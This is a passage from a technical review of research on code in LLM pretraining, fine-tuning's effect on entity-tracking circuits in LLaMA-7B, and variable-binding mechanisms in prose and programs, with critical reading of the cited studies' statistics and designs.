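They conclude that code in pretraining significantly improves general reasoning, but these numbers support this only weakly. The logic scores exactly match 8, 10 and 9 correct answers out of 22, so that gain may be a single question. The gain on science is 0.1 points. PanGu 13B, with five times the parameters, did no better than PanGu 2.6B on the law and science questions, which suggests that those two tests hardly distinguish between models at this level of ability.

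The design also has problems. Petty and colleagues point out that CodePanGu trained on about 42 billion tokens and PanGu 2.6B on about 26.5 billion, and that the models differ in their number of attention heads and some training settings. Ma and colleagues also gave CodePanGu a vocabulary of 130,044 tokens instead of 40,000. The experiment is in effect an additive design with one mixture and no prose-only baseline.

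In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) did hold the total amount of data fixed while varying the share of code, in models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. According to Petty and colleagues, who worked at the same time, these models' scores on world-knowledge tasks fell as the share of code rose, and their scores on natural-language tasks fell once code passed 25% of the data. These results broadly agree with those from the 374-million-parameter models, which is useful because the larger models had more than seven times as many parameters. But every run was competitive, with code replacing prose, so the decline past 25% could come from too much code or too little prose. The additive runs of Petty and colleagues suggest that missing prose is not the whole explanation. General Knowledge scores fell about as steeply there as in the competitive runs, although the models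 got only about a quarter of those questions right to begin with.

### How much code is best?

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a second estimate in the same region, putting the trade-off between language tasks and code tasks at 15 to 25% code. That range marks a balance between the two kinds of task, not the best share for reasoning in English. The estimate comes from a meta-analysis of 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. The researchers fitted statistical models that predict scores on 12 benchmarks from a model's size, architecture and training data. Because many developers disclose little about their data, the researchers also sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model, starting from an empty prompt, and classified them.

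A meta-analysis of released models covers more models than the paired comparisons but has the same faults. Developers who used 20% code may also have filtered their web text more carefully or worked more recently than those who used none. The meta-analysis agrees with the 25% figure of Aryabumi and colleagues, which is mildly reassuring because the two studies have different weaknesses.

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, tested higher shares. They trained nine models at each of two sizes, 240 million and 1 billion parameters, by combining three sources of web text with three mixtures:

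| Code | Web text | Curated text (Wikipedia, scientific papers and the like) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 35% | 45% | 20% |
| 45% | 25% | 30% |

They then correlated each benchmark score with the share of code. A correlation *r* of −1 means a perfectly straight decline, and 0 means no linear trend. For models with 1 billion parameters, *r* was −0.94 for HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and −0.77 for PIQA, which tests intuitions about physical objects. *r* was positive for three tasks that they group as social reasoning (0.51 for SIQA, 0.24 for CommonsenseQA and 0.35 for BoolQ), though only SIQA is specifically about social situations. They suggest that code may weaken physical reasoning because it describes no physical interactions, while helping more abstract reasoning.

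The correlations are weak evidence. The paper reports the largest one inconsistently. The text gives −0.94 for the 1-billion model, but the caption of the plot gives −0.94 for the 240-million model and −0.80 for the 1-billion model. The experiments also used only three shares of code. If one averages over the web sources to get one point per share, *r* must exceed 0.997 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. If all nine models count as separate points, the threshold is 0.67. The declines on HellaSwag and PIQA pass it, but the gains on the social tasks do not. With 20 benchmarks and two model sizes, about two correlations would pass by chance.

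In these mixtures, whenever the share of code rises by 10 percentage points, curated text also rises by 10 and web text falls by 20. Any score therefore has the same correlation with the share of code as with the share of curated text, and the opposite correlation with the share of web text. Even a perfect correlation would not show that code caused the change in scores. HellaSwag scores, for example, may have fallen because the models saw less ordinary web text about everyday life. The experiment also cannot compare some code with none, because every mixture had at least 25% code.

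In their experiments, replacing one web source with a version filtered for educational content raised scores on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters and lowered them by 4.4 points at 1 billion. If the effect of a data choice can reverse over a fourfold increase in size, small-model results, such as the slopes from the 374-million-parameter model, are an unreliable guide to Llama 2 13B.

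### From transfer to shared machinery

One could argue from these experiments to shared circuits roughly as follows. Models trained with more code do better on some tasks with English input. The code did not contain those tasks, so the models must use something they learned from code when they process English, which would mean that code and English share circuits.

The second step is reasonable and shows, in a weak sense, that something transfers, but it doesn't show what transfers. The third step works only if the shared part is something like a binding circuit, and there are at least three other candidates.

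The first is format. Code helped on COGS-vf, where the answers look a lot like Python function calls with named arguments. It hurt on passivization, which tests the same kind of recombination but requires English output. A circuit that combined familiar pieces regardless of domain should have helped with both. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), on tool use in small language models, explains how a default toward structured output could arise. Braces, quotation marks and colons are among the most common tokens in source code and rare in web prose, so a model trained on 65% code gives structured continuations a high probability from the start. Code also supplies many examples in which brackets balance and keys precede values.

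To address this objection, Petty and colleagues counted how often the models' answers had balanced parentheses. More code had almost no effect on the count, or lowered it, except on the structural cases of COGS-vf in the additive design. In the competitive design, accuracy on those cases rose while the share of balanced answers fell slightly. They conclude that code taught the models to assign arguments to the right roles. That conclusion is reasonable, but balanced parentheses are a crude measure of format, and the models could have learned other conventions of function calls. Format compliance also can't fully explain the gains of code models on the box task, where the researchers forced every model into the same answer pattern.

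The second candidate is procedural text. A program sets out steps in order, and so do worked solutions in mathematics and answers on programming forums. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks pretraining documents by their estimated influence on the answers of a 7B and a 35B model. For reasoning questions, code is heavily overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, so some code pushes the models away from their answers. StackExchange, scientific papers and mathematics are prominent too. If procedures in general help, a model might gain as much from more worked solutions in prose, and code would have no special link to English.

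Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tested which properties of code matter. They fine-tuned existing models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 instructions with answers in code, and on altered versions of the same answers. Some alterations disrupted structure, such as by deleting all whitespace. Others disrupted meaning by replacing variable names with placeholders, swapping keywords for nonsense words, or shuffling comments. They also had another model rewrite the programs as pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in plain English.

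Disturbing structure hurt performance more than disturbing meaning, especially on mathematics and code. Pseudocode and flowcharts often did as well as real code, while the numbered English steps generally did worst. The English steps described the same procedures, which counts against procedural content as the whole explanation. The split between structure and meaning is not clean, because Waheed and colleagues class pseudocode and flowcharts as disturbances of structure but found that they did little harm. Code with misleading comments or invented syntax also remained competitive, which suggests that the models gained partly from surface regularities rather than from working out what the programs do.

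The evidence that code helps ordinary language tasks at all is modest. The experiment compared four conditions: no fine-tuning, code only, natural language only, and an equal mix of both. Either the code-only or the mixed condition came first on 64% of natural-language tasks, but one of those two would come first half the time if all four conditions were equally good. The natural-language instructions also covered different questions from the code instructions, so the kind of task varied along with the kind of answer. The experiment fine-tuned models that had finished pretraining and had probably already seen plenty of code, so it may show what brings out an existing ability rather than what builds one during pretraining.

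The third candidate is data quality. Petty and colleagues note that programmers check their code with tools that catch errors, which makes it cleaner than most web text. Their prose-only models received more web text, from C4, in place of GitHub code. A fairer test would compare code with the same number of tokens of edited prose, such as textbooks. Fan and colleagues' mixtures include curated text, but its share rises in step with the share of code.

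If a model's English gets worse as code replaces prose in its training data, that is also weak evidence that it uses separate circuits for code and English, because it may only have been trained on less English.

A series of models like the one Petty and colleagues trained would still be a good place to look for shared circuits. In each model, one could trace the circuits for matched English and Python prompts and measure their overlap, then check whether the overlap and the English accuracy both rise with the share of code. The circuits have to be compared within each model, because there is no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in models that start from different random weights.

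### Mixing code in from the start or adding it later

Petty and colleagues trained their models on code and prose shuffled together. With this mixture, a single circuit may form for both at once, and there is no older circuit to reuse, extend or replace. In continued training, the base model already has circuits, and it gets much less practice on prose while it learns from the new code.

Models trained on similar total shares of code can see that code in a different order. Counting Llama 2's own training, about 20% of Code Llama 7B's training data was code, which is within Liu and colleagues' 15 to 25% range. But most of that code came in the last fifth of training, when code made up 85% of the data. The pretraining experiments support the 20% total but provide no evidence about ending training with 85% code.

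There is little direct evidence on timing, and the cleanest concerns mathematics. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 150-million-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps on general mathematical web text and worked reasoning problems. The reasoning data was introduced at the start or after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 steps. Its total amount stayed fixed, so a later start meant a higher share in the remaining steps, from 20% when it was present throughout to 100% when it was confined to the last 2,000 steps. The later the start, the worse the model predicted the answers to grade-school word problems. The latest start is the closest parallel to continued training on code, although the test measured only mathematics and the "general" text was itself mathematical.

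Ma and colleagues also tested adding code at instruction tuning instead of pretraining. PanGu 2.6B's scores went up slightly on the judicial exam (25.2 to 26.1) and down on science questions (44.5 to 43.4) and analogies (30.5 to 28.7). They conclude that pretraining is the better stage for improving general reasoning. However, the instruction set had only 150,000 examples with code, against 50 GB of Python in pretraining, so the two conditions differ in the amount and kind of code as well as its timing. To isolate timing for a model like Code Llama, its developers would need to train a second model on the same 2.5 trillion tokens in shuffled order.

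## The entity-tracking circuit of LLaMA-7B before and after fine-tuning

Test scores don't identify which of a model's heads changed during further training. To find these changes, Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit that LLaMA-7B uses for a simple version of the box task, then ran the same heads in three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained on conversations that users had shared online. Goat-7B was trained on synthetic arithmetic problems with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. FLoat-7B was trained on the same problems with all its weights free to change.

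Each prompt listed seven objects in seven boxes labeled with random letters and ended with an incomplete sentence about one box, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ... Box F contains the". No object moves between boxes, so the task requires binding objects to boxes but not tracking changes. A model that names one of the seven objects at random scores 0.14. The original prompts by Kim and Schuster put the box first ("Box F contains the apple"), which lets a model answer by finding the earlier "Box F contains the" and copying the next word. Prakash and colleagues put the object first so that "Box F contains the" no longer appears earlier in the prompt.

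On 500 English prompts, LLaMA-7B scored 0.66 and Vicuna 0.67. Goat and FLoat, both fine-tuned on arithmetic, each scored 0.82, which is 16 points above LLaMA-7B.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later part of the model. *Path patching* replaces it along a single route, for example only where one particular later head reads it, so it can show which heads pass information to which. Prakash and colleagues paired each of 300 prompts with a noise prompt of the same form, but with random objects, labels and question. They took a head's output from the noise run, fed it to one destination in the normal run, and calculated

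score = (p_patch − p_org) / p_org,

where p_org is the normal probability of the right answer and p_patch is its probability after the replacement. A score of −0.5 means that the replacement halved the probability, so the head had been sending something useful to that destination.

The search runs backwards from the answer. The heads whose direct route to the output mattered most became group A. The heads that mattered most to group A became group B, and two more rounds gave groups C and D. This produced 90 heads. Path patching ranks heads but sets no cut-off, so Prakash and colleagues then tested each head by removing similar heads from the circuit and checking whether the remaining circuit did at least 1% better with the head than without it. That left 72:

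| Group | Heads | Where it works | What it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, Structure Reader | 5 | The queried label in the list | The words around that label | Information about that part of the list, to C |
| C, Position Detector | 20 | The label in the question | The same label in the list | The position of the right object, to B |
| B, Position Transmitter | 7 | The last token | The label in the question | The same position, to A |
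| A, Value Fetcher | 40 | The last token | The right object in the list | The object itself, to the output |

Heads are counted separately at each text position, so one head can appear more than once. For example, head 23 of layer 11 is in groups B, C and D. The circuit uses 67 distinct heads out of LLaMA-7B's 1,024, plus all the MLP layers, which the search did not cover.

Information passes between the groups in two ways. D's output changes what C copies, and C's output changes what B copies, whereas B's output changes where A, the Value Fetchers, looks. The last token therefore receives the object's position before the Value Fetchers look at that place in the list and copy "apple" from it.

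Prakash and colleagues checked this route by blocking all heads at one position from attending to another, then lifting the block layer by layer. The last token had to attend to the question's label in the early layers and to the correct object in the later ones, as expected from the circuit.

### Position rather than name

To establish what each group carries, they used *desiderata-based component masking*. A desideratum here is a pair of prompts together with the answer that should appear if the patched heads carry a certain kind of information. Suppose the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, in that order, and asks about Box X, so the normal answer is "document". The patched activations come from a second prompt, which lists a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C and ends in one of three questions:

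| If the heads carry | The second prompt ends | The original prompt's answer becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Box B contains the | cup |
| The label in the question | Box Y contains the | pot |
| The position of the object | Box C contains the | cross |

The answer "cross" is evidence of position information because "cross" is third in its own list, as "computer" is in the second prompt's list, and the second prompt never mentions "cross". The method uses gradient descent to learn which heads in a group to patch, with a penalty that keeps the selection small, so it can find heads that have an effect only together. Patching heads one at a time would miss them.

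All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object. Five of the seven Position Transmitters and 14 of the 20 Position Detectors carried its position. The Structure Readers carried none of the three kinds of information tested, so their name describes only what they attend to. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) restates the circuit and lists the heads that passed the test. The 14 detectors are in layers 1 to 11 and the five transmitters are in layers 11 to 19.

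"Position" turned out to be hard to define. Prakash and colleagues varied the second prompt and measured how often the original answer still moved to the same place in the list. It did so 38% of the time with extra words between the object and its box, 35% with a sentence about boxes at the start, and 25% with an extra box and object at the start. When the box came before its object ("Box C contains the disk"), the rate was 16%, close to the 14% expected by chance. They suspect that the model counts pairs of boxes and objects from the start and also tracks how the sentence relates them. Even the 38% rate leaves most answers unexplained, so position is at most the main part of what these heads carry.

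The effect of word order matters for any comparison with code. `x = 3` puts the name before the value, the reverse of these box sentences. Patching from a box sentence into a Python prompt could therefore fail because of word order, even if the model used the same heads for both.

### The old heads in the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, with mean ablation of every other head. They also traced new circuits in Goat and FLoat by the same procedure and found 175 heads in each. The table gives the accuracy of every circuit in every model:

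| Model | Full model | LLaMA's 72 heads | Faithfulness of the 72 | Goat's 175 heads | FLoat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms" concludes that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters" how the model works. Vicuna's results fit reuse well, but Vicuna hardly improved on LLaMA. For the arithmetic models, a faithfulness of 0.88 or 0.89 overstates how complete the original circuit is, because most of that figure is accuracy LLaMA already had. The original heads account for only 0.06 of FLoat's 0.16 accuracy gain over LLaMA, and for a gain of 0.07 in Goat. The rest of the improvement in both models depends on other heads.

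The 72 heads outperform random circuits of the same size, which scored 0.00 to 0.01. This baseline is easy to beat, since guessing among the boxes would score 0.14. Switching off most of the model's heads at random evidently breaks the model.

Splitting the gain this way gives only a rough guide, because ablated accuracies do not strictly add. Heads may work better together than alone, and removing some heads can even help. LLaMA scored 0.77 when only the heads of Goat's circuit were active, compared with 0.66 for the full model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that LLaMA has *negative heads*, which make the right answer less likely. If so, part of Goat's improvement may come from weakening or outweighing those heads, which would neither improve the old circuit nor build a new one. Goat's 175 heads gained only 0.04 from fine-tuning (0.77 to 0.81), compared with 0.16 for the full model. FLoat's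 175 heads gained 0.13, so this explanation fits FLoat less well.

The larger circuits in Goat and FLoat each contain 54 of the 72 entries in LLaMA's circuit, in the same groups. The overlap coefficient is 54/72, or 0.75, and the Jaccard overlap is 54/193, or 0.28. Prakash and colleagues call each larger circuit approximately a superset of LLaMA's, which somewhat overstates a 75% overlap. The loss is partly due to how heads are labeled. Thirteen of LLaMA's Value Fetchers are missing from Goat's group A, but the published lists show five of them in Goat's group B, at the same token position. However, head 3 of layer 21, which Prakash and colleagues use to illustrate LLaMA's Value Fetchers, appears nowhere in FLoat's circuit.

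By the same lists, Goat and FLoat share only 40 of their 68 Value Fetchers, although both trained on the same arithmetic. Some of this difference must come from LoRA, chance in training, or the search itself, and the same factors could account for some of each model's difference from LLaMA.

Prakash and colleagues also report that the added heads do the same jobs as the old ones. The masking method supports this for the Value Fetchers, selecting 56 of 68 in Goat and 60 of 68 in FLoat. The claim is less clear for the two position groups, where the method selected only about half of the heads in each model, compared with about 70% in LLaMA. Unselected heads may still carry position, since the penalty discourages selecting redundant heads. Group D grew from 5 heads to 39 in Goat and 38 in FLoat, and nobody knows what its heads do. So a large share of the added heads are known only to occupy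 the same place in the circuit as the old ones.

Another test suggests that even the 175-head circuit is incomplete. With all 68 of its Value Fetchers switched off, the full FLoat model still scored 0.51, while LLaMA scored 0.19 without its 40. Other heads in FLoat can evidently fetch the object, either as backups or as regular contributors that the search missed.

These results show that fine-tuning on arithmetic both reuses and extends the original circuit. The circuit's heads still work, somewhat better than before, but the full improvement depends on many heads outside the circuit.

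### Copying outputs from the tuned models into LLaMA

To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching, copying the outputs of one group of heads at a time from a tuned model into LLaMA. For most groups they copied only the heads that the masking method had picked out in the tuned model's circuit, but for group D they copied every head.

Copying the Value Fetchers' output from the tuned model into LLaMA raised LLaMA's accuracy to that of the tuned model. Copying the Position Transmitters' output also raised it substantially. The activations were therefore compatible enough to be copied between models, and the tuned models transmitted better information about position.

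The Value Fetcher result does not by itself show that those heads improved. They write the answer into the residual stream at the last token, so copying their output from a model that answers correctly more often should help, wherever the improvement arose. The patch also used heads from the larger circuits, so it did not test whether the original 72 had improved. The Position Transmitter result is more informative about the mechanism, since those heads pass on a location that the unmodified LLaMA still has to use.

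*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives some independent support for comparing models this way. It compared Gemma 3 1B with four versions, each fine-tuned on a single task, and found that the cosine similarity between their activations (1 means the same direction) stayed above 0.96 at every layer. But when a sparse autoencoder split the activations into many separate features, those features drifted apart steadily during fine-tuning. Activations can therefore stay similar overall while the parts a circuit depends on change.

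### The box task with changes of state

Kim and colleagues retested FLoat on their own version of the task. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | LLaMA 7B | FLoat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 28.67 | 27.55 |
| Untouched boxes | 97.93 | 89.33 |
| Changed boxes | 4.34 | 5.85 |

FLoat beat the other model by 1.5 points on changed boxes, but both scored far below the random baseline of 14.1. FLoat did worse on untouched boxes.

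Kim and colleagues note that their numbers should not match those of Prakash and colleagues, because the tasks differ. In Kim and colleagues' version, the list says "Box 0 contains the car" and the answer uses the same form, so a model can find the phrase and copy what follows. LLaMA did this almost perfectly. Prakash and colleagues put the object first in the list, and LLaMA got only two thirds right, which left room for FLoat to improve.

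The difference in tasks explains why the scores disagree but also limits what the circuit can explain. Fine-tuning on arithmetic made LLaMA better at linking an object to the label after it, but not at tracking changes. A full account of entity tracking must include heads that respond to the operations that cause those changes.

### Other circuits before and after fine-tuning

Later studies disagree about how far fine-tuning changes a circuit, partly because their base models differed in how well they already did the task.

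Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John, and traced the circuit again after between 1 and 100 passes (epochs) through the data. They measured performance by the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the repeated one. After one epoch, the new circuit had a gap of 6.22, and the original circuit's gap in the same fine-tuned model was 1.2 smaller. After 100 epochs, the new circuit had a gap of 26.65, and the original circuit's was 0.41 smaller. The original circuit therefore achieved about 80% of the new circuit's performance after one epoch and over 98% after 100.

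The original heads had grown stronger. One name mover paid less attention to the repeated name, and a former backup head became a regular name mover. New heads also joined the circuit, but they duplicated existing roles. Fine-tuning the model to give wrong names instead did most of its damage to heads in the original circuit, and retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanisms within a few epochs.

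This is stronger evidence for reuse than the LLaMA results, but the conditions favoured reuse. GPT-2 already completes about 98% of these sentences correctly, according to *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), so training mostly made it more confident. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that studies of tasks like this one miss what happens when fine-tuning teaches a model something it does badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem. Training all the weights raised accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, from 18% to 79%. They extracted a circuit at each of several checkpoints by scoring the connections (*edges*) between components and keeping the top 5%.

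The components of these circuits changed little, but the edges changed two to three times as much. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. Two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, showed the same pattern on addition and subtraction, with more change in the larger models. Wang, Hu and colleagues contrast this with the results of Prakash and colleagues and of Chhabra and colleagues, who found mainly added components.

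The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads, not the edges between them, so LLaMA's heads may also have been rewired. A circuit with 5% of all edges probably touches most of the model's components, so the set of components would almost have to stay stable. The change rate adds up differences between successive checkpoints, so an edge that repeatedly crosses the cut-off is counted several times. More basically, the circuit found before fine-tuning reproduces the behaviour of a model that mostly gets the sums wrong. It may never have been a circuit for arithmetic, in which case there is little point in asking whether fine-tuning preserved it.

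Still, their setting is more relevant to some code models. DeepSeek LLM 7B, for example, got most questions about changed boxes wrong before continued training on code, so it is more like Pythia on arithmetic than GPT-2 on names.

The kind of training may matter too. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits in Qwen models before and after training for mathematical reasoning. In a model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers, about two thirds of the base model's circuit heads stayed active and many new ones joined, so they describe the new heads as extending the old circuit. Fine-tuning on worked solutions also added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most of the added heads stayed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added only a few, and these joined and left the circuit as the reward changed. Continued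 training on code is closer to fine-tuning than to reinforcement learning, since it too teaches the model to predict a given text.

The causal evidence for the new heads is weak. Switching off about five to ten of them lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, which matches a drop from 9 to 8 correct answers out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of ablation raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The circuits also came from different prompts for each model, based on how that model usually starts an answer, so some "new" heads may reflect the new style of answer rather than a new ability.

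The measured overlap also depends on whether one compares neurons or whole layers. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared the 200 most important MLP neurons in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, on refusing requests, naming capitals and matching verbs to subjects. Only 8 to 29% of the neurons were the same, although they were concentrated in the same layers in both versions. This is compatible with Prakash and colleagues' results, because they included every MLP layer whole in their circuit and so would not have detected a change in which neurons mattered within a layer.

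*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) tracked the 300 most important edges behind a bias in favour of one's own group and against others. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 88 to 92% of them. GPT-2 Large kept only 10% of the edges for negativity towards outsiders, and Llama-2 kept 2% of those for favouring insiders. Fine-tuning Llama-3 to reduce the bias left none of its original insider edges but 84% of those in a combined circuit for both attitudes. A mechanism is unlikely to vanish while a circuit that includes it mostly survives, so some of these losses probably reflect an unstable ranking of edges. The findings are still a reason not to generalise from one circuit in one 7-billion-parameter model, and Prakash and colleagues say that the question needs more tasks and more models.

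### No code model among them

None of the three fine-tuned models that Prakash and colleagues studied had trained on a dataset of code. Later papers sometimes obscure this, as when Chhabra and colleagues describe the study as covering fine-tuning on code, mathematics and instructions. Prakash and colleagues mention code only as background, citing earlier reports that it improves models. No one has independently repeated the comparison on a code model. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adapts the path-patching search and uses Goat-tuned models as teachers for other models, but it builds on the LLaMA result without checking it.

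No published study appears to trace a circuit in both a base model and the code model trained from it. The later studies cover names, arithmetic, reasoning and bias, and mostly use short fine-tuning runs on narrow data. Continued training on code lasts hundreds of billions of tokens, so the model has far more opportunity to reorganise, but it also sees more varied text on which the old heads might stay useful. The results for LLaMA make it reasonable to expect that some of the old binding heads would survive, but they give no estimate of how many.

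Llama 2 13B and Code Llama 13B would be a good pair to try, since the code model scored more than twice as high on changed boxes. Repeating the LLaMA experiment on them would need only the published method and two openly available models.

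## Binding variables in programs and binding entities in prose

A code model can reuse its base model's binding circuit only if binding takes roughly the same steps in programs as in prose. Studies of binding in prose search large general models for the signal that links a name to its attribute, while studies of binding in programs mostly train small transformers from scratch only on assignments. The two groups of models share no weights, so researchers can compare their algorithms but not their attention heads.

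### Tags that mark which words belong together

Feng and Steinhardt propose that a model gives each pair in a text an abstract tag, a *binding ID*, and adds it to the activations of both members. In their example of Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, "Alice" and "France" carry tag 0, and "Bob" and "Thailand" carry tag 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag. In symbols,

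activation at entity e of pair k = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at attribute a of pair k = f_A(a) + b_A(k),

where f encodes the word and b encodes the pair. The tags on the entity and its attribute need not be the same vector, as long as the model can match them.

They tested this mainly in LLaMA-30B. When they replaced the activations at "France" with those from another text whose first country was, say, Italy, the model answered as if Alice lived in Rome. They held the activations at later words fixed, so the replacement could not change how the model had processed the rest of the text. They also changed the apparent positions of the tokens, which is possible because LLaMA applies position inside its attention heads instead of storing it in the residual stream. Giving "Alice" the apparent position of "Bob" barely changed the answers, so the tag is not simply the token's position in the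 text. The tag could still encode whether a pair came first or second, which would fit the position signal that Prakash and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B.

Feng and Steinhardt ran a sharper test that changes only the tag. They averaged the difference between activations at the second country and at the first over 500 samples. Averaging cancels the countries' identities and leaves the difference between their tags, b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this vector to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. This intervention reduced accuracy on the original pairing from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the pairs matched again. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

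The distance between tags also affects how well the model tells pairs apart. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs, then gave each pair a new tag made by combining measured tag differences in various proportions. The model answered at chance when the new tags were close together and answered well when they were far apart, even when the new tags were unlike any they had measured. They call the space of these combinations the *binding subspace*.

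In their experiment most relevant to code, they erased the tags in texts with three people and three countries, then added tags measured on another task. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy on people and countries |
|---|---|
| The same task | 88% |
| All the people first, then all the countries | 87% |
| People and the foods they like | 80% |
| Shapes and their colours | 71% |
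| People and short biographies | 47% |
| No tags | 30% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

The weak result for biographies is unsurprising, since each biography is about a sentence long and the method alters activations at only one token. The other rows are good evidence that the model uses a common format for binding across topics and sentence patterns. But every task was in English, and transferring a tag doesn't show that the same heads write or read it.

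The format is not universal either. On a multiple-choice task, the instruction-tuned model Tulu-13B appeared to tie each option directly to its letter. Copying in activations from the ends of the options in a prompt with the letters swapped almost completely reversed its answers. If the model had used matching tags, its answers should not have changed, because the options were in the same order in both prompts.

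### Three ways to find a bound word

Two or three pairs are an easy test. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to as many as 20 groups and found that a model's sense of a group's position becomes unreliable in the middle. The model then relies on two other signals as well. They separated the three with a pair of prompts:

| | Order of the list | Question | Answer |
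|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second prompt | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the last token's residual stream from the second prompt into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. If the stream carries the group's position, the model should answer "jam", the second drink or food in the original list (the *positional* mechanism). If it carries the name in the question, the model should look up Ann and answer "ale" (the *lexical* mechanism). If it carries a pointer to the word "pie" itself, the model should answer "pie" (the *reflexive* mechanism).

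An answer of "pie" might also mean that the patch had copied a finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original prompt. The same patch did not produce "cod", as expected if it carried a pointer to a word that the original prompt lacked. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", so the model could name a word absent from the original prompt.

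The reflexive mechanism exists because attention only looks backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can store Tim's name, and a question about Tim can use that name to find "tea". The activation at "Tim" cannot store "tea", because the model has not read that word yet. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model instead stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and retrieves it when it reads "tea" in the question.

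In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers fell near the right position, which suggests that the model's positional information was approximate. Lexical retrieval mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and reflexive retrieval when it came first.

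They combined the three signals in a formula that adds a bell curve around the patched position to a spike at each of the lexical and reflexive targets. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for predictions from position alone. These scores compare distributions averaged over many interventions, so they don't measure how often the formula predicts individual answers correctly.

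These results help explain the modest position effect in LLaMA-7B. In the box sentences of Prakash and colleagues, the object comes before its box, so reflexive retrieval should play a large part. Their patching tests probably could not have detected reflexive retrieval, because they took activations from a prompt with different objects, and a pointer to one of those objects would have had no target in the original prompt. In `x = 3`, the name comes first, so a question about `x` should favour lexical retrieval. A circuit traced on "The apple is in Box F" may therefore be the wrong one to look for in Python.

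Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. None is a code model. The only one of their ten tasks that involves code lists small Python dictionaries, each with a name and a country, and asks in English for one entry, such as the country that goes with a given name. They ran this task only on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and both showed the same mixture of mechanisms as on the English tasks.

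This is mild evidence that Python punctuation doesn't make the model use a different algorithm. However, the dictionaries are fixed records in which no variable takes its value from another and no value changes. Each patch also came from another prompt of the same task, so the experiment could not show whether the model uses the same heads for the dictionaries and the English sentences.

### A transformer that learns to follow assignments

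Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs of 16 assignments followed by a query. Each line assigns a letter either a digit or the value of another letter. To answer a query for `w` after `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, the model must follow three links. The dataset was balanced across chains of one to four links, and each program contained distractor assignments, some of which branched off the correct chain.

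Training went through three phases. For the first 800 steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% when the model began copying the number on the first line, or on the second line if there was one there. This shortcut often works because a long chain usually starts near the top of the program. The model later learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs passed 99.9%. The same phases appeared in all six runs from different random starts.

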